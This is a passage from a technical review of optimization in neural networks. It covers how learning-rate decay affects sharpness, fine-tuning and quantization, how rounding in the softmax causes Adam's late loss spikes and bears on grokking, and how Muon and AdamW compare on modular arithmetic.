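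The proof covers a two-layer network with artificial Gaussian noise added to its gradients. To test the idea on real images, Li and colleagues added a small, easily memorized patch to CIFAR-10 photographs. The network with a low initial rate learned the patch immediately, while the one with a high initial rate learned it only after the rate dropped. The low-rate network relied too much on the patch and was less accurate on unmodified photographs.

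Adding noise to the hidden units and reducing that noise partway through training gave the same theoretical guarantee with a low learning rate. The benefit therefore seems to come from noise that decreases during training, and a learning-rate schedule is only one way to provide it. As with other forms of simplicity bias, learning the simpler pattern first presumably helps only if that pattern isn't spurious.

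Andriushchenko, Varre and colleagues (2022), in *SGD with Large Step Sizes Learns Sparse Features*, studied what happens during the plateau, when large steps make the weights jump from one side of a valley to the other and the loss stops falling. Their experiments suggest that the network comes to rely on fewer features during this time, and that a longer plateau strengthens the effect.

A single feature whose weight is a product uv shows how noise can have this effect. Suppose the feature is useless, so that the derivative of the loss with respect to uv is pure noise, equal to g at one step and −g at the next. Each step multiplies u + v by one of the factors 1 − ηg and 1 + ηg, and u − v by the other. After two steps, both have been multiplied by 1 − η²g², and uv by (1 − η²g²)². With ηg = 0.5, the feature loses 44% of its weight in two steps. At a tenth of the learning rate, it loses 0.5%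 in two steps and only 5% in twenty. Noise also shrinks a useful feature's weight, but a consistent gradient keeps restoring it.

Higher learning rates are not always better, however. In *Where Do Large Learning Rates Lead Us?*, Sadrtdinov, Kodryan and colleagues (2024) trained image classifiers at many constant rates, then either continued training at a low rate or averaged the weights from several late checkpoints. In most runs they kept the length of the weight vector fixed, because in networks with normalization layers the effective step size otherwise changes as the weights grow.

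Starting rates low enough for training to converge gave mediocre solutions that neither lowering the rate later nor averaging could improve. The best results came from starting in a narrow band just above the convergence threshold, where the loss hovers around a nonzero level. Networks that started in this band and then trained at a low rate reached higher accuracy than any constant rate gave, and the choice of low rate hardly mattered. Starting above the band lost this advantage unless the rate then decreased gradually through it. In a synthetic task with known features, networks relied on fewer features as the starting rate increased to the top of the band. As it increased further, they gradually lost the ability to learn useful features.

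Sadrtdinov and colleagues also tested whether the resulting networks were in the same valley. They moved in a straight line from one network's weights to another's and measured the barrier, which is how far the error rises above a linear interpolation between the errors at the two ends. If two networks each have 5% error but the network halfway between them has 30%, the barrier is at least 25 percentage points.

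When a network trained at a rate in the good band was trained further at different low rates, the resulting solutions were close together, with almost no barrier between them. When the starting network had been trained at a higher rate, the solutions differed in accuracy and, at the upper end of those rates, had clear barriers in training error between them. A barrier also appeared when a network first converged at a very low rate and then trained at a much higher one, which moved it out of its minimum and into a better one. This is good evidence that the high-rate phase can determine which valley a network ends up in, at least for image classifiers that fit their training data.

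### What decay does to the loss

Developers of language models long used cosine schedules, which lower the learning rate throughout training. Many now prefer warmup-stable-decay schedules, which hold the rate constant after warmup and lower it only near the end. These schedules also make it easier to isolate the effect of decay, because runs with and without decay can share the same weights until decay begins.

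The loss typically drops quickly once the decay starts. Suppose the loss in one direction is ½hx² and each gradient carries noise of variance s². At a constant rate η, the noise keeps x away from the minimum, and the average excess loss settles at

ηs² / (2(2 − ηh))

When ηh is small, the excess loss is about ηs²/4, so cutting the learning rate to a tenth removes nine tenths of it. This part of the improvement comes from less noise in the steps and doesn't require the network to learn new features.

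*Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates* (2024) compares the loss surface to a river valley with steep sides and a gently sloping floor. At a high learning rate, the weights bounce between the sides as they move along the valley, and decaying the rate brings them closer to the floor. In a test with GPT-2, one run kept its rate constant from 20 to 25 billion tokens, while another branched off at 20 billion and decayed its rate. The loss dipped in the middle of the straight line between the constant-rate run's weights at 20 and 25 billion tokens, as it would between points on opposite slopes. It fell smoothly along the line between the weights at the start and end of the decay.

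The decayed network had therefore moved down the side of the valley it was already in, but the place where it ended had a different shape. If the valley had the same width everywhere, its curvature wouldn't change during the descent. Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025), in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, measured the 25 largest eigenvalues of the Hessian in a language model with 160 million parameters. Only the largest rose while the learning rate was constant, and only early on, but all 25 rose during decay. The stability results suggest this should happen, because training can remain stable at sharper points when the learning rate is lower, although the theory for Adam with small batches is incomplete.

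Averaging the weights from several constant-rate checkpoints also brings a network closer to the middle of the valley. In the same 160-million-parameter model, averaging lowered the loss less than decay did and led to flatter points. Decay therefore has an effect that averaging doesn't, and the difference matters when someone later changes the weights.

### Decay and fine-tuning

Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a smaller dataset, for example to make it follow instructions. Suppose it moves the weights by Δ. If the gradient of the original loss was already small, that loss rises by roughly

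½ ‖Δ‖² κ

where κ is the curvature in the direction of the move. A sharper model will therefore tend to lose more of what it learned in pretraining.

Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, tested whether the benefits of decay outweigh this drawback. They trained 1-billion-parameter models on 350 billion tokens and 8-billion-parameter models on 500 billion. The table compares models that kept a constant learning rate to the end with models whose rate fell to zero over the last quarter of training. AlpacaEval tests how well a model follows instructions, TruthfulQA tests whether its answers are truthful, and MMLU tests its knowledge of academic and professional subjects.

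| | 1B, constant | 1B, decay | 8B, constant | 8B, decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining loss (validation) | 2.431 | 2.360 | 2.119 | 2.005 |
| Average score before fine-tuning | 58.0 | 58.5 | 66.3 | 67.1 |
| AlpacaEval after fine-tuning | 84.0 | 82.3 | 79.7 | 77.3 |
| TruthfulQA after fine-tuning | 43.4 | 40.2 | 42.5 | 39.9 |
| MMLU after fine-tuning | 35.9 | 36.7 | 42.7 | 43.7 |
| Average after fine-tuning | 54.4 | 53.1 | 55.0 | 53.6 |

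The models with decay were better before fine-tuning but worse on average after it. Compared with the best of six decaying schedules at each size, the advantage of a constant rate shrinks to 0.3 points for the smaller model and 1.1 for the larger. It was 0.7 points for a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 2 trillion tokens. These gains are small, and for the models in the table they come from AlpacaEval and TruthfulQA. The models with decay stayed ahead on MMLU at both sizes, but the constant-rate model trained on 2 trillion tokens was ahead on MMLU as well.

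Yano and colleagues tuned the fine-tuning rate separately for each model, so the constant-rate models didn't do better just because one rate happened to suit them. They also measured sharpness, as the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues, and it was two to three times as high after decay. Among the 1-billion-parameter models, sharper ones tended to score lower after fine-tuning (a correlation of −0.71), but only a handful of schedules were compared.

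In *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, Watts, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the length of the decay instead. They trained models with 60 million parameters on 192 billion tokens and fine-tuned them on computer code. Decaying over the last 20% of training gave the lowest pretraining loss. Decaying over the last 5%, the shortest period they tried, gave the best trade-off between learning code and keeping the original abilities. Raising the peak rate above the value that gave the lowest pretraining loss also improved this trade-off. They checked the formula above and found that it usually overestimates the damage, so it works better as a rough upper bound than as a prediction.

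The timing is similar in larger public models. In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) estimated sharpness by adding random noise to the weights and measuring how much the predictions changed. In SmolLM3, with 3 billion parameters, and Apertus, with 8 billion, sharpness stayed flat while the learning rate was constant and rose steeply when the decay began. Fine-tuning SmolLM3 also caused much more forgetting when it started from checkpoints saved after that point. Springer and colleagues reported in 2025 that models can become harder to fine-tune the longer they train. Rofin and colleagues argue that much of this effect comes from learning-rate decay rather than the amount of data, but they acknowledge that the evidence from SmolLM3 and Apertus is correlational. SmolLM3's developers chose when to start the decay, which makes a coincidence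 less likely, but they could have changed other things at the same time.

The learning rate during fine-tuning has the opposite effect. In four models with about 1 billion parameters each, Rofin and colleagues found that higher fine-tuning rates caused more forgetting even when the fine-tuning loss was the same. As steps get longer, the loss improves by less and less, while the model's internal representations drift roughly in proportion to step length. On a quadratic loss, for example, a step halfway to the minimum achieves 75% of the loss reduction of a full step, with half the drift. These runs used a constant rate after warmup, so the learning rate alone determined which of the solutions with equal training loss the model reached.

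### Decay and quantization

Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits to save memory. At 4 bits, a weight can take only 16 values within its group, so rounding moves nearly every weight a little. As with fine-tuning, the damage depends on how far the weights move and how sharp the loss is.

In SmolLM3, Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues found that the loss added by quantization stayed roughly level for most of about ten trillion tokens at a constant learning rate, then rose sharply during decay. In their own 160-million-parameter runs, they started the decay at different points, so total training ranged from about 12 to 100 billion tokens. Quantization error rose during each decay and ended at a similar level regardless of training length. At full precision, a model made by averaging weights was worse than the decayed models, but after 3-bit quantization it had a lower loss than all of them.

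How well a model survives quantization depends on the peak learning rate as well as the final one. Runs with peak rates of 0.001 and 0.003 reached similar losses at full precision, but the run with the higher peak degraded less when quantized. A cosine schedule with a much higher peak also had lower loss and lower 4-bit quantization error than a warmup-stable-decay schedule, even though the cosine schedule ended at a very low rate.

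Watts and colleagues also found that the best model at full precision was not the best after rounding. In their 60-million-parameter models, decaying the learning rate over 20% of training gave better results before 4-bit quantization, but decaying it over 10% gave better results afterward. They also found that quantization did far more damage after 192 billion training tokens than after 12 billion. Error stayed constant in the 160-million-parameter runs, but those used warmup-stable-decay schedules and far fewer tokens per parameter, while the growing damage appeared under cosine schedules. When Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues compared the two schedules directly, error grew noticeably with training length under cosine decay. Under warmup-stable-decay, it grew more slowly in a 70-million-parameter model and not at all in a 160-million-parameter model. More data may still make small models fragile,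 but studies that use only cosine schedules probably exaggerate the effect.

The most direct test of whether sharpness is responsible varies the sharpness while keeping the learning-rate decay. Watts and colleagues took a checkpoint of OLMo-2 with 1 billion parameters, trained on 4 trillion tokens, and decayed the learning rate over another 50 billion. One run used AdamW alone, and the other added sharpness-aware minimization. The model trained with sharpness-aware minimization was slightly worse at first, averaging 42.9 on benchmarks against 43.2. But its score fell 40% less under 4-bit quantization and 31% less after fine-tuning on mathematics problems. It had no such advantage after fine-tuning on a dataset about music, and Watts and colleagues don't know why.

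## Adam's late loss spikes and grokking

The catapults in the last section happen within the first few steps of training. Adam can also produce sudden loss spikes long after a network has fitted its training data. On small arithmetic problems, these spikes tend to coincide with jumps in test accuracy, which suggested that an instability in Adam might cause grokking. Later work traced the spikes to a rounding error in the loss calculation and found that networks can grok without them.

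### The slingshot cycle

In *The Slingshot Mechanism*, Thilak, Littwin and colleagues (2022) trained a two-layer transformer with about 450,000 parameters to do division modulo 97. In this arithmetic, a ÷ b is the number c for which b × c leaves the same remainder as a when divided by 97. For example, 3 ÷ 2 = 50, because 2 × 50 = 97 + 3. They trained the network on some of the 9,312 possible problems and tested it on the rest. They used Adam with a learning rate of 0.001, an ε of 10⁻⁸ and no weight decay.

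Training accuracy was near perfect by about step 300, but accuracy on the unseen problems began to rise only after about 100,000 steps. In between, the network went through a repeating cycle that Thilak and colleagues called the slingshot. The weights of the last layer grew rapidly while the training loss stayed near zero. Then the loss spiked, and the network got some of its training examples wrong again. The norm of the last layer's weights then levelled off, and the loss fluctuated until the next period of growth. The earlier layers' features hardly changed while the last layer grew, but they changed quickly once the growth stopped. Without explicit regularization, the researchers saw grokking almost only at the onset of slingshots.

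They then varied ε. Smaller values gave more cycles and earlier grokking. At 10⁻⁵, the largest value, there were no slingshots, and the network still hadn't generalized after 500,000 steps. Every run in this sweep that grokked also had slingshots.

Slingshots also appeared with AdamW and RMSProp, and in both image classifiers and arithmetic models. They didn't appear with SGD or with Adagrad, an older adaptive optimizer that divides the gradient by the root of the sum of all past squared gradients. Unlike Adam's average, that sum can never shrink, which is a hint that a shrinking denominator plays a part in slingshots. On the division task, SGD with momentum had no slingshots and didn't generalize within 1.5 million steps at any of three learning rates.

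Slingshots and accuracy were less closely linked on images. Vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10 usually reached their best test accuracy after the slingshots began, but at some settings they reached it before the first slingshot.

Thilak and colleagues guessed that the last layer's weights grow until the loss curves too sharply for Adam's effective step size. Curvature in the direction of the update did peak at the end of each growth phase. But they acknowledged that they had no satisfactory theory of the cycle.

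### When Adam's denominator lags behind

When gradients shrink, v falls, which can push Adam past its stability limit. The larger gradients that follow should raise v and restore stability, but Bai and colleagues showed why this correction can come too late.

The running average v rises only when the current squared gradient is larger than v. Since v also averages over earlier, larger gradients, the current gradient may be far below √v. The gradient can then grow for many steps while v keeps falling.

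In a run by Bai and colleagues on the loss ½θ² with β₂ = 0.99, the preconditioned curvature passed its limit at step 782, but v didn't start to rise until about step 845. In between, √v fell by about 0.5% per step, almost as if the gradients were zero. At that rate, the ratio η/√v climbs from its limit of 38 to about 52 in 63 steps, where each step roughly triples the oscillation and the loss rises very fast. When they lowered β₁ to 0.6 and β₂ to 0.5, v followed the gradients closely and the loss oscillated only mildly.

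They found the same lag in larger models. A transformer with about 10 million parameters had seven loss spikes, and before each one, v shrank in several layers by a factor of β₂ = 0.999 per step. In a language model with 187 million parameters, lowering β₂ made spikes less frequent. In a small network trained with Adam, the preconditioned sharpness exceeded its stability limit at ten steps, but the loss spiked only seven times, when the curvature in the direction of the gradient was also above the limit.

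Bai and colleagues prove that the full cycle occurs for one weight with a quadratic loss, where the curvature is constant. Their evidence for larger networks is experimental, and they expect changes in the loss surface to contribute too in large models. The quadratic case also matches slingshots poorly, because the curvature of the cross-entropy loss approaches zero as a classifier becomes more confident. Something else may therefore bring back the large gradients.

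### Softmax collapse

A classifier's last layer outputs one number per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The cross-entropy loss is minus the logarithm of the correct class's probability. If a class has probability p, the gradient of the loss with respect to its logit is p − 1 for the correct class and p for any other class. These gradients sum to zero over all the classes.

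Suppose there are three classes, with logits of 9, −9 and −9, and the first class is correct. Each wrong class has a probability of about 1.5 × 10⁻⁸. The exact gradients are therefore about −3 × 10⁻⁸ for the correct class and 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ for each wrong class.

Standard software first subtracts the largest logit from all three, so the softmax sum becomes 1 + 3 × 10⁻⁸. A 32-bit floating-point number can represent 3 × 10⁻⁸ accurately, but it can't represent this sum, because the next available number above 1 is about 1.00000012. The sum rounds to 1, so the correct class has a probability of exactly 1, and both its gradient and the loss are exactly zero. The wrong classes keep their gradients of 1.5 × 10⁻⁸, so the three gradients no longer sum to zero.

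*Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues, 2025) named this error softmax collapse. It occurs when the correct class's lead, which is its logit minus the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the other logits, exceeds a threshold set by the number format. Unlike the margins in earlier sections, this lead isn't scaled by the norm of the weights. *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen, 2026) put the threshold at about 16.6 for 32-bit numbers, 36.7 for 64-bit numbers and 5.5 for bfloat16, a common 16-bit format. The lead in the example is 17.3, which is above the 32-bit threshold.

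A network can reach such leads because cross-entropy loss keeps falling as the logits grow, even after the network gets every training example right. Prieto and colleagues found that, after that point, the cosine similarity between the updates to the output layers and the direction that only scales up the logits reached 0.9.

They argue that collapse explains why networks often fail to grok without weight decay. Their main evidence comes from fully connected networks that learned addition modulo 113. With a moderately large training set, test accuracy began to rise without weight decay, then stopped rising when collapse set in. Computing the softmax with 64-bit numbers delayed the collapse and allowed test accuracy to rise further. With only 40% of the problems in the training set, collapse came before test accuracy had improved, even at 64 bits. In a separate test, setting the correct class's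 gradient to zero by hand stopped generalization in a similar way.

### From a rounding error to a slingshot

Liu and colleagues showed that collapse can also set off a loss spike. Their explanation starts with the last layer, which has one row of weights for each class. If the layer below outputs the feature vector h for an example, gradient descent changes each class's row by −η times the loss gradient with respect to that class's logit, times h. These logit gradients normally add up to zero, so the average row W̄ doesn't move.

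After collapse, the logit gradients add up to r, the total probability of the wrong classes. If there are K classes of equal size and h̄ is the average feature vector, each step changes the average row by

−(ηr/K) h̄

The rounding error therefore pushes W̄ in the direction opposite to h̄. Once W̄ is no longer zero, it affects the features in turn. The gradient of the loss with respect to an example's features now contains the term rW̄, so each step changes h̄ by about

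−ηr W̄

Because W̄ points away from h̄, this makes h̄ longer, and a longer h̄ pushes W̄ further away. In the long run, both vectors grow by a factor of 1 + ηr/√K per step.

With K = 10 and r = 5 × 10⁻⁸, which is just small enough for collapse, the two vectors would need about 44 billion steps to double at a learning rate of 0.001. But when gradients are far smaller than ε, Adam behaves like gradient descent with a learning rate of η/ε, which is 100,000 at the default ε. The doubling time is then about 440 steps. These estimates are rough because the formula describes gradient descent, but they suggest why the feedback doesn't affect SGD at ordinary learning rates.

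The growth is uneven because examples nearer to the decision boundary have a larger r. Their features move faster, so examples of the same class drift apart. Eventually one example's lead falls back below the threshold, and its correct-class gradient jumps from exactly zero to about 10⁻⁷. By then, Adam's averages have adapted to much smaller gradients.

Liu and colleagues estimated the resulting step for a single weight, with η = 0.001, β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.95. The average gradient before the spike was about 3 × 10⁻⁹, and they took 2⁻²³, or 1.19 × 10⁻⁷, as the size of the returning gradient. Adam's averages then become

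m = 0.9 × (3 × 10⁻⁹) + 0.1 × (1.19 × 10⁻⁷) ≈ 1.46 × 10⁻⁸

√v = √(0.95 × (3 × 10⁻⁹)² + 0.05 × (1.19 × 10⁻⁷)²) ≈ 2.7 × 10⁻⁸

and the size of the step is

0.001 × (1.46 × 10⁻⁸) / (2.7 × 10⁻⁸ + 10⁻⁸) ≈ 4 × 10⁻⁴

The measured updates are consistent with this. Just before the spike, the changes in the last layer's weights were around 10⁻⁵. At the spike, they clustered around 4 × 10⁻⁴ and −4 × 10⁻⁴, so a large share of the weights moved the same distance, as in sign descent, and the loss returned to the level of random guessing. The large gradients then raise v, which shortens the following steps and lets training recover until the next cycle.

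The estimate explains the size of the spike better than the contrast with the steps before it. A steady gradient of 3 × 10⁻⁹ would produce steps of 2.3 × 10⁻⁴, but steps of 10⁻⁵ imply that a typical weight's gradient was closer to 10⁻¹⁰. With that value, the predicted step at the spike falls only to 3.3 × 10⁻⁴, so the main result still holds.

### Testing the rounding explanation

The most direct test is to change the numerical precision. The slingshots disappeared when Liu and colleagues trained entirely with 64-bit numbers, and also when they used 64 bits only for the loss calculation and kept the weights at 32 bits.

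A second test targeted the feedback between W̄ and h̄. A zero-sum projection, which subtracts the average from the logit gradients so that they add up to zero again, also eliminated the spikes. So did batch normalization just before the last layer, which subtracts the average feature vector. Batch normalization in earlier layers did not eliminate them, which explains why Thilak and colleagues had still seen slingshots in a network that used it.

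The exception was ResNet18, a residual network, which had no slingshots on CIFAR-10, while four other image classifiers had them in all 20 runs. In ResNet18, the probability r kept falling quickly. Since W̄ and h̄ grow at a rate proportional to r, the feedback never became strong.

Liu and colleagues also switched from Adam to plain gradient descent as soon as the training loss reached exactly zero, using a learning rate of 100,000 to match Adam's largest effective rate. The loss spiked at about the same point as under Adam, but gradient descent never recovered. They conclude that the onset of the spike depends on step size and not on adaptivity as such. That seems right, but no one would train a network from the start with such a high learning rate, so in practice slingshots are specific to optimizers that amplify tiny gradients.

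The effect of ε fits this explanation, since raising ε to 10⁻⁵ lowers the largest effective rate from 100,000 to 100. It fits the account by Bai and colleagues equally well, because a larger ε also limits the preconditioned curvature. Changing the numerical precision distinguishes the two explanations. A narrow network trained with 32-bit numbers had loss spikes both early and late in training, but with 64-bit numbers only the early ones remained. The early spikes came from the edge of stability and the late ones from rounding, so a single run can have both.

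Liu and colleagues also argue that late spikes can't come from high curvature, since the Hessian goes to zero as a classifier's predicted probabilities for the training labels approach 1. This argument is weaker than the precision test because Adam's stability depends on the preconditioned Hessian, which can be up to 100 million times larger than the Hessian itself at the default ε. They also found that slingshots were more common at lower learning rates, which is hard to explain because a lower learning rate reduces η/ε. They suggest that larger steps keep training away from sharp minima, but they don't test this.

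Barron and colleagues derive a more precise role for ε when training uses weight decay. At equilibrium, AdamW's normalized gradient balances the pull of weight decay on each weight. While a gradient is much larger than ε, its normalized size stays close to 1 even as the gradient shrinks, so the lead keeps growing. Once the gradient falls below ε, its normalized size shrinks too, and weight decay can stop the growth. Gradients fall like e^(−lead), so the lead should level off near ln(1/ε).

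The predicted limit on the lead, ln(1/ε), is 18.4 for the default ε of 10⁻⁸. This is slightly above the 32-bit threshold of 16.6, so the default is just small enough to cause collapse. For an ε of 10⁻⁷, the limit is 16.1, slightly below the threshold. In runs with an accurately computed loss, the lead levelled off at 17.9 for an ε of 10⁻⁸ and at 27.4 for 10⁻¹², close to the predicted 18.4 and 27.6. Without weight decay, the lead kept growing past ln(1/ε), so this cutoff doesn't strictly apply to the original slingshot experiments.

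### Larger datasets and language models

Slingshots also occur on larger datasets. Liu and colleagues saw them with full-batch Adam on all 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. Minibatches make them rarer, because the examples that haven't collapsed continue to produce gradients, which keeps v from becoming too small. In a convolutional network trained with batches of 256, about half of the examples had collapsed after a million steps without causing a spike. The logits still grew unusually fast, and removing W̄ slowed this growth. However, Thilak and colleagues did see slingshots with minibatches, in a vision transformer trained on the full dataset with batches of 512.

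Collapse also happens in language models, but it has different effects. In a model with 110 million parameters, about 4,000 of the 131,000 tokens in each batch had a loss of exactly zero. Many were in highly predictable phrases, such as the end of "example.org". Computing the loss with 64-bit instead of 32-bit numbers made the logits grow faster, to an average of 498 instead of 183. Liu and colleagues attribute this to uneven word frequencies, which can create a large W̄ without any rounding error. In their model, this W̄ was aligned with the features instead of opposed to them, so the rounding error partly counteracted it.

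Slingshots are therefore a poor general explanation for loss spikes in language-model pretraining. Barron and colleagues also note that leads this extreme are uncommon in standard large-scale training.

### Do the spikes cause grokking?

In a run by Liu and colleagues on modular division, test accuracy jumped at every loss spike and reached 100% after 500,000 training steps. They suggest that each spike moves the network out of its current low-loss state and lets it resume training from a better point.

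The comparisons that first suggested a causal link are less convincing. Raising ε to 10⁻⁵ removes slingshots, but it also shrinks every update once gradients fall below ε. SGD's updates always shrink in proportion to the gradient. In both cases, the network may have failed to generalize because its weights had almost stopped moving. Liu and colleagues cite an estimate by Lyu and colleagues that gradient descent would need about 10¹⁰⁰ steps to grok with cross-entropy and no weight decay. If that estimate is roughly right, 1.5 million steps of SGD are weak evidence about whether spikes are necessary.

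There is also direct evidence that grokking doesn't require slingshots. Weight decay was already known to cause grokking. In the appendix to their paper, Thilak and colleagues found that as they increased weight decay, the slingshots disappeared and the network reached high accuracy on unseen problems much sooner, although training was still unstable. They also fixed the lengths of the last layer's inputs and weights, and at one setting the division network still grokked with no sign of instability.

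Prieto and colleagues got networks to grok without weight decay by preventing collapse. They replaced the exponential in the softmax with a function that grows much more slowly, x + 1 for positive logits and 1/(1 − x) for negative ones. With this change, which they call StableMax, fully connected networks learned modular addition from the same 40% training set on which they had previously stayed at chance level. Their weight norm rose substantially as they learned, so grokking doesn't require the weights to shrink.

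Their other method changes the optimizer to remove the part of each gradient that points along the current weights, so the updates can't simply scale up the network. With this change, SGD reached 100% test accuracy on subtraction modulo 113 within 400 steps, without weight decay or an adaptive denominator. It generalized with no delay after fitting the training data. Neither Adam nor its instability is therefore necessary for finding a solution that generalizes.

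But both methods change more than the rounding. StableMax is a different loss function, and an update at right angles to the weights keeps their norm nearly constant, which is a form of regularization. Barron and colleagues kept the standard loss and rewrote the formula so that it never adds a tiny number to 1, and the slingshots disappeared. They calculate the gradient for the correct class as minus the sum of the other gradients, which gives −3 × 10⁻⁸ in the three-class example.

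The table shows their results for a small transformer that learned addition modulo 31 with AdamW and weight decay. All rows except the second use 32-bit numbers for the loss.

| Loss calculation | Test accuracy, ε = 10⁻⁸ | Test accuracy, ε = 10⁻¹² |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.3% | 96.4% |
| Standard, 64-bit | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Corrected | 100.0% | 99.6% |
| Zero-sum projection | 97.9% | 48.9% |
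| StableMax | 97.3% | 95.6% |

Networks trained with the corrected loss had no spikes, yet they generalized better and sooner than those trained with the standard 32-bit loss. The poor result for the zero-sum projection shows that removing the spikes doesn't fully repair the gradient. In the three-class example, the projection gives the correct class a gradient of −1 × 10⁻⁸, a third of the true value. With 31 classes, it gives only 1/31 of the true value, so learning nearly stalls.

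Weight decay can produce grokking by itself, so these runs don't show what Adam does alone. Barron and colleagues also trained two-layer networks without weight decay to compute a² + b² modulo 97, with an ε of 10⁻¹⁶. With the standard loss, test accuracy had reached 61% when collapse began around step 1,250, and the spike that followed cut it to 23%. With the corrected loss, accuracy kept rising to 85%. In this task, the spike destroyed a solution that was already generalizing, and most of the progress happened without a spike.

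Prieto and colleagues suggest that slingshots may prevent complete collapse, which could explain why spikes help on modular division. A collapsed example no longer supplies a gradient for its correct class, and a spike brings that gradient back. If so, the spikes help mainly by restarting learning that the same rounding error had stopped.

Barron and colleagues offer another explanation for networks that have layer normalization before the output and no weight decay. In such networks, larger weights before the normalization don't change the logits, but they make each step smaller relative to the weights. A spike that enlarges those weights therefore acts like a learning-rate decay. This may not be the whole explanation, because Liu and colleagues say they left out layer normalization in their main modular-division experiments. If the run with stepwise gains used that setup, its spikes must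 have helped in some other way.

The most informative experiment would repeat the original division task with Adam, no weight decay and an accurately computed loss. Liu and colleagues removed slingshots by using 64-bit numbers but don't report test accuracy for those runs, and Barron and colleagues used other tasks. If the network still grokked without spikes, the spikes would be a side effect on the division task too. Adam could still make grokking happen in a practical number of steps, because its denominator keeps the weights moving after the gradients have become tiny.

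## Whether AdamW and Muon learn different modular-arithmetic circuits

Addition modulo 97 has only 9,409 possible problems, and two networks that solve all of them give the same answers. If AdamW and Muon lead to different solutions, the difference must be in how the networks compute those answers. Networks trained with Muon usually grok sooner, and in some experiments their internal computation is more spread out. But no experiment so far shows that the two optimizers produce different algorithms.

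### Adding by rotation

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, worked out how a small transformer adds modulo a prime p after grokking. It works like a clock face with p evenly spaced numbers. To add b to a, you start at a and move the hand b places further, and going past the top takes care of the remainder. More generally, a clock of frequency k puts the number a at the angle 2πka/p. The network represents each number by the cosine and sine of this angle and finds the position of the sum with the identity

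cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

and the matching one for the sine. Each candidate answer c then gets the score

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

which is 1 for the right answer and lower for all others.

One frequency is enough in principle, but a small error could then change the answer. With p = 97 and k = 1, an answer that is off by one scores 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer. Adding the scores for k = 1 and k = 10 raises the right answer's lead from 0.002 to 0.20, because a wrong answer that scores close to the right one at one frequency scores lower at the other. The trained network used a few of the available frequencies.

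Two networks can therefore use different frequencies, or a different number of them, and still run the same algorithm. A different algorithm would combine a and b differently. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) found networks that average the positions of a and b instead of multiplying their cosines and sines. The midpoint of two points on a circle lies in the direction halfway between them, and that direction also determines the sum. Which algorithm a network learned depended on its hyperparameters, so the optimizer might matter too.

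### Which part of Muon speeds up grokking

Tveit, Remseth and Skogvold (2025), in *Muon Optimizer Accelerates Grokking*, trained transformers on five arithmetic tasks modulo 97 and on finding the parity of 10-bit numbers. Across all tasks and three versions of the softmax, the networks took an average of 102.89 passes through the data to reach 95% validation accuracy with Muon and 153.09 with AdamW. The researchers used the same strength of weight decay for both optimizers but didn't report learning rates. They suggested several features of Muon that might explain why it was faster, but didn't test them separately or examine what the networks had learned.

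*The Active Ingredient in Muon's Grokking* (Wang, 2026) tested Muon's parts separately, using a one-layer transformer that learned addition modulo 97 from 40% of the problems. AdamW trained the embeddings (the vectors that represent the numbers) and the output layer in every run, as is usual with Muon, so only the updates to the hidden matrices differed. Muon orthogonalizes each of these updates, then multiplies it by a factor that depends on the matrix's shape. The table gives the average number of steps over five runs.

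| Update for the hidden matrices | First reaches 95% | Stays above 95% from |
|---|---|---|
| Orthogonalized and scaled (full Muon) | 1,856 | 1,856 |
| Orthogonalized only | 1,744 | 1,744 |
| Scaled only | 3,088 | 4,932 |
| AdamW | 2,372 | 4,488 |

Removing the scaling did no harm, while removing the orthogonalization lost Muon's whole advantage. Wang concludes that orthogonalization is the active ingredient.

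Orthogonalization evens out the singular values, but it also fixes the length of each step, however small the gradient is. Without it, the steps shrink with the gradient, so a learning rate that suits Muon may be far too low. Wang reports results for the version without orthogonalization only at learning rates between 0.0003 and 0.003.

A similar ablation on addition modulo 113 suggests this matters. In *Post-Grokking Collapse at the Representation–Readout Interface in Muon-Trained Transformers*, Janati, El Maghraoui and Belfatmi (2026) removed both the orthogonalization and the normalization before it. The reduced optimizer needed a learning rate of at least 0.3, ten times the rate they chose for full Muon. At 0.3 it grokked after 3,100 steps, compared with 5,400 for the fastest Muon setting. A higher rate also speeds up weight decay if the coefficient stays the same, and every reduced run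 that generalized eventually broke down with an infinite or undefined loss. Still, Wang's ablation may have measured the effect of step length as much as the effect of orthogonalization.

Muon's lead also depends on the task. On subtraction, full Muon took 8,925 steps on average and failed to grok in one run out of five, while AdamW took 5,850 and grokked in every run. Wang attributes this to the scaling factor. Removing it cut Muon's time to 6,230 steps, still slower than AdamW. On multiplication, Muon was faster, taking 1,850 steps to AdamW's 2,250.

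The ranking can also reverse depending on how speed is measured. A version of Muon with no scaling and one round of orthogonalization instead of five first reached 95% accuracy on addition after 1,395 steps, compared with 1,750 for full Muon. But its accuracy later collapsed in six of eight runs, sometimes to below 40%, and on average it didn't stay above 95% until step 3,800. Full Muon's accuracy never fell back in those runs.

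The stricter measure also has a weakness, because a longer run has more chances to drop below 95%. In a separate sweep at the same learning rate, full Muon again first reached 95% at step 1,856 but didn't stay above it until step 4,744. The paper doesn't explain the difference, but longer training is one possible cause.

### Collapse after grokking

Muon looked much less stable than AdamW when Janati and colleagues trained their networks for 100,000 steps. All nine Muon settings lost test accuracy after grokking, as did four of the seven AdamW settings that grokked. In five runs at the settings chosen for comparison, test accuracy was below 95% at 137 to 321 evaluations with Muon and at no more than two with AdamW. This comparison somewhat favours AdamW, because the researchers chose AdamW's setting for stability and Muon's for speed.

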